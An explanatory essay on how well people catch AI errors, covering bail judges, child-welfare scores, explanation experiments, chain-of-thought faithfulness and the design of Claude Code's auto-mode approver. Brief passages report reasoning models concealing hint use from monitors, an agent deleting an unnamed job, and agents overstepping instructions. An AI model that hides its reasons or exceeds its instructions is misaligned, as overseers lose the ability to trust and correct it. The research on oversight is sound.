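Misconduct rates among defendants the judges released were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

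The 90% figure is fairly robust. It has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and it changed little when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society or relied less on extrapolation. The claim about random release is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Both depend on estimates of how people in jail would have behaved if released.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their results in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise.

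Angelova and colleagues divided all 62 judges into two groups to find out what distinguished the better ones. They called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise, so the high-skill group is broader than the 10% who probably beat it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Experience, gender, political affiliation and legal training made no clear difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

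Both groups also used the algorithm's own inputs in nearly the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone, then compared the judges with the predictions. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while low-skill judges did worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm didn't have.

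Low-skill judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient than high-skill judges towards defendants the officer had given warnings about, although those warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

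Recent shocks also affected the two groups differently. Low-skill judges became stricter after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide, while free before trial. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for defendants unconnected with that crime fell by 5.6 percentage points. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed after such cases. The low-skill judges may well have felt strong unease about the next defendant, but someone else's case had caused it.

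The study is weaker evidence about the impressions a nurse forms at the bedside. These judges usually decided from the written report, before the video hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. A judge who spent an hour with each defendant might notice more, although she would still get poor feedback on her impressions.

### Hiring managers and child-welfare screeners

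Hiring managers also learn from one-sided feedback, because they see how the people they hired turn out but not the people they turned away. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could overrule the results of a job test. Angelova and colleagues report that managers who frequently overruled the test made worse hires overall, which suggests that their exceptions reflected mistakes or bias more than inside knowledge. This kind of comparison could mislead, because a manager with few good applicants might both make more exceptions and hire weaker staff. In the bail study, judges' override rates had no clear relation to their performance, so a high override rate is not by itself a sign of bad judgement.

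A study of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a more encouraging result. When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has used government records on the family to give most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

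Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some facts about families, so workers had been seeing incorrect scores. Most were close to the correct ones, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could use the fault to check whether people notice when a real system goes wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

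Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) returned to the question with a fuller statistical analysis in a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They first confirmed that the workers hadn't simply ignored the program. After it arrived, workers investigated 77% of the highest-risk cases, up from 65%, and 49% of other cases, down from 61%. The researchers then compared cases that should have had the same score. By their estimates, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. If workers had just followed the screen, they would have investigated fewer of the cases whose displayed score was too low.

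The workers resisted only partially. When the fault removed the need for a supervisor's approval, the odds of an investigation fell by about a fifth, other things being equal. Fogliato and colleagues also describe a slight automation bias in cases where the program required approval.

The fault did not affect families at random, which makes the 1.7 hard to interpret. Families with missing facts may have been at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. The investigations fit this explanation, since cases scored too low more often led to services for the family or to the reopening of an old case. Workers may therefore have been responding to real danger without suspecting that the score was wrong. If so, the distinction hardly matters for the children involved, but the result is weaker evidence that reviewers can detect faulty software.

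In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions among caseworkers and found that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If workers elsewhere do the same, a fault that lowers a high score to a middling one may do less damage than one that makes it very low.

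### Experiments on people and AI together

Courts and hotlines are only two settings. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which measured how well people and AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and so could override it.

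The results are in Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the task was to choose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when she approves or rejects, the shortfall was 0.27. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than the better partner alone by 0.19, though this gain was not statistically significant.

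Combining people with the AI beat either alone by 0.46 when the people were better to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One of the experiments shows this pattern across two tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI. People sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People identifying birds from photographs were right 81% of the time alone, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

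The individual results varied widely, and much of the variation remains unexplained. The experiments also predate today's models and often used artificial tasks, so the averages are a poor guide to what will happen in any particular workplace. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) nevertheless rely on the analysis in *Humanwashing* to argue that a "human in the loop" doesn't guarantee safety, and that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The second claim goes further than the data, because when the AI was the better partner, the combination did worse than the AI alone but still much better than people alone. A stronger model can improve the team's results even if the team falls further behind the AI.

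Accuracy is also an incomplete test of a veto, because it counts every mistake equally. The reviewer with 56 vetoes lowers the accuracy of her system from 99% to 94.6%, since she stops 50 right decisions to catch 6 wrong ones. Suppose an error does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop. Without her, the 10 errors do 200 units of harm. With her, the 4 remaining errors do 80 and the needless stops do 50, a total of 130. She reduces the harm by about a third, but she would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

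### Why the results differ

The studies seem to conflict partly because they make different comparisons. In the bail study, researchers compared judges with an algorithm that was working as intended. In the Allegheny County study, researchers compared how workers treated wrong and correct scores, but did not test whether the workers predicted harm better than a properly working program. The workers might have caught many faulty scores and still, like most of the bail judges, done worse than a program that was working properly.

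The errors were also of different kinds. Hotline workers could look up a family's records themselves and had heard what the caller said. If a faulty query had turned a long history into a zero, they may have had evidence that the score was wrong, just as anyone who sees the professor can see the broken leg. The bail algorithm's errors were mostly different. The researchers estimated that about 14% of the defendants it recommended releasing would have committed misconduct, but the reports often contained little to show which ones. Errors were far more common than in the example of 10 in 1,000, and most judges still couldn't find them.

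In the break-even formula, this is a problem with *F*/*H*. Taking the task more seriously or feeling more strongly won't improve that ratio if the person can't see anything that distinguishes wrong decisions from right ones. The better bail judges show that even a thin file can contain useful facts the algorithm leaves out, but long experience doesn't teach everyone to spot them.

A reviewer's unease about an AI agent's request is most likely to be a better guide when she knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder that no program has opened for a year, and she feels uneasy because she half remembers a colleague mentioning the folder at lunch. The agent has no record of that conversation, and a call to the colleague would settle the matter. If she is uneasy only because another agent deleted the wrong files last week, she is closer to the judge who has just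 heard about a homicide.

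## Does it help the reviewer if the AI states its reasons?

A reviewer who feels uneasy about an AI's decision will usually want to know how the AI arrived at it, but she can check the decision even without stated reasons. A loan officer who sees only a score of 82, for example, can compare it with her own impression of the applicant, check that inputs such as salary are correct, and look up how many past applicants with the same score repaid their loans.

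None of this lets her find a faulty step. Suppose the applicant earns €3,000 a month and gets a yearly bonus of €6,000, which the program treats as monthly. The inputs are right and scores of 82 are usually reliable, so she finds nothing wrong. If the program listed "income of €9,000 a month" among its reasons, she would probably see the mistake at once.

But reasons also persuade the reviewer, so an explanation that exposes one mistake may make her more likely to accept several others. Only experiments can settle whether stating reasons helps overall.

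### Persuasion and checking

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so nobody could do well just by copying it. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short expert-written argument for an LSAT answer.

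On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. In signal detection terms, people became less ready to object but no better at spotting errors.

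On book reviews, however, the explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants therefore learned to rely on the AI less.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people accept wrong answers because checking them is too much work. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, which went through a wall if the AI was wrong.

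Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which took effort to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze step by step. In one version the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent.

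Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *B* what the reviewer gains by catching the error, and *k* the effort of checking. If a check always finds the error, checking is worth the effort to her when *pB* > *k*. A good explanation lowers *k*. But *B* is only her own gain, which may be far smaller than her employer's loss from a missed error, so a clerk with 200 invoices to clear by five o'clock may sensibly skip a check that the company would want her to make.

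The maze is a favourable case for stated reasons, because every wrong route crossed a wall that anyone could see. Mistakes can be harder to spot in a loan decision, where the program can give five true facts about an applicant and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### What explanations do to a gut feeling

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) examines how people combine explanations with their own intuition. Its 26 participants thought aloud as they worked. Half judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant saw two kinds of explanation. One showed how much each fact or word had counted towards the AI's prediction, and the other showed two similar past cases with the AI's predictions and the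 true answers.

Some people overrode the AI because they had a strong feeling about the answer itself. One participant knew that truck drivers hauling private goods can earn a lot, and so ignored the AI's prediction about a driver. Others overrode the AI because they saw it give weight to a fact they considered irrelevant, or because they knew of a limitation that made its prediction unreliable.

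Participants with only a weak feeling looked to the explanation for help, and if they found nothing wrong with it, they tended to go along with the AI. This is a problem for anyone whose unease is real but hard to put into words. A nurse who can't say what troubles her about a patient may defer to the AI when it lists normal measurements, even if none of them addresses her worry.

Highlighting words in the biographies also interfered with reading. One participant complained that it made them "think less". In the study's exploratory figures, explanations that gave each fact a weight did not improve decisions and made people accept more wrong predictions. People who saw similar cases instead did better than either people or the AI alone. Chen and colleagues think these examples left people freer to form their own view first. The figures are only suggestive, because the study had 26 participants,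 most of them experienced with machine learning.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that such explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or when the model provided clickable sources. The sources also made people more likely to accept correct answers.

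Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check the answer for themselves. They gave high-school graduates difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model (a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers). There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. The first two columns of figures below restate the study's results as hit rates and false alarm rates, and *d′* (sensitivity) and *c* (reluctance to object) are calculated from them.

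| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 46% | 25% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 49% | 34% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning trace rejected as many wrong answers as people with no explanation, and fewer right ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers. Arguments on both sides made people about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as the full trace did, and more willing to object. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a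 difference of seven points could easily be chance.

People's opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to its value. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the reasoning trace only 57%. They accepted 87% of the answers whose trace they found helpful, but judged only 56% of those answers correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they judged 67% correctly.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results on two kinds of task. In the first experiment, 27 students worked on visual puzzles that required finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They were right 37% of the time alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy.

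Explanations helped a great deal on LSAT questions. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six. Those who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. On the questions the AI got wrong, the explanation group answered 47.5% correctly, compared with 27.5% in the answer-only group. Cohen and colleagues print the same statistical test result for this last comparison as for overall accuracy, so it is unclear how reliable the difference is.

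This may be because a reader can compare a verbal argument with the wording of an LSAT question, but has to translate it into shapes to check it against a visual puzzle. The same principle could explain why a line on the drawing helped with the mazes and written directions didn't. However, Cohen and colleagues used different models and explanations for the two tasks, and they say their experiments can't isolate the cause.

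The layout of the reasons also matters. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with one error planted in some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts. But they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps, and the formats they preferred led to more false alarms and to high trust with little willingness to check.

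Reviewers of AI agents have more to read, because an agent takes many actions in a row. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read a detailed log of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

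### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Even a careful reviewer can be misled if the AI's stated reasons did not produce its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that led to the decision.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasons are complete is to plant a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model now answers C. If this happens far more often than chance would explain, the hint must have influenced the model. If the model argues for C from the facts and never mentions the professor, its stated reasons leave out something that affected the answer.

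*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The model could still reach the right answer, which suggests the answer did not depend on every written step.

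Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave reasoning models the hint test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a survey of this work, James Chua and Owain Evans found reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, but tested them only with hints that invited the model to agree with the user. The survey also describes research on how easily someone can monitor a model through its reasoning. A model can seem faithful in what it writes and still leave out important factors, and how often this happens varies sharply between model families.

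Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model contradicts itself across a pair of questions, such as by saying yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

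Users may not see the trace itself. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead.

The importance of an AI stating its real reasons depends on what the reviewer is checking. If a model offers a mathematical proof, she can check each line, and how the model found it doesn't matter. A loan decision is harder to check. Suppose a program refuses an applicant because of his postcode but gives unstable income as the reason. If his income is steady, the loan officer can discover this and overrule the refusal. If his income is unstable, she will find that the stated reason is true and never learn that the postcode decided the case.

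### Keeping the agent's arguments from the approver

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. By default, the agent asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, another language model decides whether to approve the riskier actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but none of the agent's own comments.

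An agent that states its reasons might talk the approver into a bad decision. In an example adapted from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the agent had also said that the job definitely belonged to the user, the approver might have believed it. Without that claim, the approver sees only a vague request and an attempt to delete a job the user never named.

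The approver also doesn't see what the agent's tools return, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could plant instructions there. As a result, even if the agent looked up the right job, the approver can't tell whether the agent got the name from that search or made it up.

Anthropic tried other arrangements on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The approver did worse when it could also read the agent's comments and the tools' output. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the proposed actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Hiding the agent's comments doesn't prevent every error. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

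Judging the action alone can also work even if a model conceals its reasoning from its monitors. Reading the reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless, so Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary.

These tests involved a model, and people may respond differently. The students who answered LSAT questions did much better with an explanation. A person can also ask a colleague or open the file, while the model has to decide from what it is given. For a human reviewer, it may be enough to separate the agent's claims from the facts. For example, "This folder is safe to delete" is a claim, while the date someone last opened the folder is a fact that the computer can supply without relying on the agent.

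### What to put on the reviewer's screen

A reviewer deciding whether to veto an AI most needs facts she can check independently, a realistic estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong, and a description of what will happen if it is. An explanation written to satisfy the person affected, who may have a legal right to one, might not include any of these.

The evidence that stated reasons help the reviewer is strongest when they involve facts that are easy to check, such as a route that passes through a wall or a source that opens with a click. But the check has to be very easy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind links, so showing the relevant line of a bank statement is safer than linking to the whole statement.

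Estimates of uncertainty have a more mixed record. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, but on the review tasks the researchers first had to adjust the confidence scores to match how often the AI was right. In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues on visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, while people who saw explanations corrected 16%, though the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant. On LSAT questions, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and showing the probabilities did not improve accuracy. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which marking uncertain words in a model's answer made people rely on it less, but often slowed them down and did not reliably help them tell good answers from bad.

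None of these experiments tested whether describing the consequences helps, but there is a good argument for it. The expected loss from approving a request unchecked depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the chance of an error. Suppose an agent asks to rename a file and is 80% likely to be right, with a loss of €20 if it is wrong. It also asks to delete a customer database and is 99% likely to be right, but a mistake would cost €50,000. The expected losses are €4 and €500. A reviewer who saw only the two percentages would probably check the renaming instead of the deletion. If the screen also showed that a recent backup of the database existed and would take an hour to restore, she could reasonably approve both.

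## Do people use the veto when they should?

A well-designed screen helps only if the reviewer looks at it and objects when something is wrong. Suppose a clerk has approved 199 genuine invoices today and the 200th is fake. Its bank account number differs from the one in the company's records, and both numbers are on her screen, but she approves it. She may have relied on the program's "OK" without comparing the numbers, been too tired to notice the difference, or stopped comparing them weeks ago because they always matched. These failures are easy to confuse, but longer breaks would help only with tiredness.

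### Automation bias, fading attention and rare errors

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to rely on the machine instead of checking. It can affect the first case of the morning as much as the last, even if the machine is often wrong. Anchoring is a related effect in which a person who has already seen the machine's answer starts from it and adjusts too little.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, tends to decline over a long watch. This can happen without any advice from a machine, as when a night guard watches a bank of monitors. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that vigilance experiments typically use signals that appear only briefly. Similarly, the supervisor of a driverless fleet may miss the only sign of trouble if his mind wanders for two seconds.

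Rarity also makes people miss things, even when they have plenty of time to look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) first reported this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, with airport luggage and mammograms in mind. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, but only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have breast cancer. In the laboratory, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

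People may miss rare targets because they learn to give up sooner when they seldom find anything. Researchers call this a low quitting threshold, and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses of rare targets to incomplete searches. People also become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically lowers both hits and false alarms, which signal detection theory describes as a rise in the response criterion, *c*.

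People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, and tiredness alone doesn't explain this. In an experiment in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two targets during the same search, one more common than the other. They missed the rarer one more often and took longer to spot it, although a general loss of attention should have affected both. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern in a game about finding illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk who catches the wrong totals that turn up every day may therefore still miss a forged signature that turns up once a year.

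People don't always miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Rarity may matter less when an error is easy to spot.

Some of the reluctance to veto is sensible, because under the break-even formula a reviewer needs stronger evidence to object when errors are rarer. Suppose an error does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop. If one decision in ten is wrong, the reviewer should stop any decision that doesn't look clearly right. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she should stop a decision only if the evidence she sees is at least about ten times as likely when a decision is wrong as when it is right. A low error rate doesn't excuse her from looking for that evidence.

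The break-even table doesn't account for the rarity effect, because it keeps the reviewer's hit rate fixed as the system's errors become rarer. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and its reviewer catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. The developer then reduces the errors to 10 in 1,000. If the reviewer still caught 80%, 2 would get through, but if her hit rate fell to 50% because errors had become rare, 5 would. The company would still be much better off than before, though by less than it probably expects.

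### Doctors and a failing heart-sound program

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical staff notice when a reliable AI begins to fail. In a randomised trial run from the University of Marburg in Germany, 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors.

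The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a sign that something had gone badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call this procedure cognitive forcing. It is meant to prevent anchoring by making people form their own view first, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

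Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI, which was right on 90% of the sounds. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations there (their hit rate) and accepted about four in ten.

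Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, six (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. The question itself may have suggested the idea to some of them, so even the higher figure could be an overestimate.

Automation bias fits these results better than rare errors or long monitoring does, though Schlicker and colleagues say only that it may have been one reason. The AI was wrong on half the sounds in the third block and all of them in the fourth, and participants could take a break after the first 20 sounds.

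#### Why judging first did not help

In the last block, the people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The first group's unaided accuracy in judging the sounds did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but seeing the AI's answer led them to change right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

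This can happen to a reasonable person. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of sounds correctly by herself, believes the AI classifies 96% correctly, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, exactly one is right. She expects to be right and the AI wrong on 0.75 × 0.04 = 3% of all sounds, and the reverse on 0.25 × 0.96 = 24%. She should therefore expect the AI to be right in eight disagreements out of nine, which is a reason to defer even though she has formed her own view first.

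Her reasoning is sound as long as the AI is still right 96% of the time. She should then disagree with it on 27% of sounds, or two or three in every ten. If the AI is always wrong, she will disagree with it whenever she is right, which is seven or eight times in ten. With a 96% accurate AI, seven or more disagreements in a block of ten sounds would happen by chance less than once in 100 blocks. The failure would be obvious to anyone counting the disagreements, but a doctor who considers one sound at a time can attribute each disagreement to her own mistake.

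The trial's measurements fit this account. Participants who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were no worse than before. Their confidence also fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question themselves instead of the program, but they present this as an exploratory finding that needs confirmation.

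The paper also lists several limits. The participants worked in a laboratory on one isolated task, with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order and the AI's accuracy fell quickly to 0%, whereas a real fault might be subtle or come and go. In the last block, the wrong advice came with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. More than a third of the participants were still in training, although experience made no difference to the results. The groups were also small, and the gap between them in the last block was little more than one sound in ten. The trial gives good reason to doubt that judging first is enough, but only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

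### Approving an agent's commands

A programmer who uses an AI agent may face dozens of requests for approval in an afternoon. Each request stays on the screen until she answers, and nearly all are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people reject the harmful ones.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful could run, whatever the tester chose. The command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6%. The automated approver in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

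| | Automated approver blocked it | Automated approver allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two figures are calculated from the totals. If every command had needed approval from both the person and the model, the pair would have stopped 943, only six more than the model alone, as would be expected if the person hardly looked at the commands.

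Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop could reflect fading attention, but it could also reflect how rare dangerous commands were, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests expects another. The people who get through 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest. Even early on, before fatigue could have had much effect, about five in six testers approved the command.

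Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but says that Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their *d′* would be about 0.8 and their *c* about 1.5, compared with 2.1 and 0.2 for the reviewer of 1,000 recommendations. They would be somewhat worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones and far more reluctant to object. These figures don't show whether a tester who let a command pass had read it.

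In earlier tests by Anthropic, the automated approver also made mistakes, wrongly blocking 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 and missing 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company said at the time that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

#### How far to trust the comparison

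Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its own product, making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. A programmer who might lose a month of her own work has more reason to read a command than someone paid to complete a session. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of what programmers do at work, although only a very large correction would bring it near 89%.

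Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

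The 3% rejection rate is weaker evidence than the planted command because it doesn't show whether the rejected requests were dangerous. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only that one. A user who rejects 30 might have caught it, or might have rejected 30 harmless requests and approved the dangerous one.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so people who routinely approve its single commands are evidently willing to refuse it something. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. This is plausible, because a plan arrives before the work begins and its consequences are easier to judge than those of one command among 50. But users can also reject a safe plan because they want a different feature or have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch dangerous plans.

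Many users have turned off some permission requests. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Most of those rules covered programs that can run arbitrary code, so they allowed nearly any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Measures of how carefully people read requests don't cover these cases, because the user never sees a request.

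People sometimes stop a determined agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test in which an open-source maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Someone who approves fewer actions may still be supervising the agent by interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more turns, where a turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops. They interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times.

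Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience. New users check each action before it happens and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also pay more attention to the few moments that matter.

That is a plausible reading, but the rise from 5% to 9% may partly reflect experienced users' longer turns, which contain more actions they might interrupt. In a separate study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a novice's instruction typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users interrupt about once every 100 actions and experienced users about once every 130. The comparison is rough because the second study rated people's knowledge of the task, not how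 long they had used the tool.

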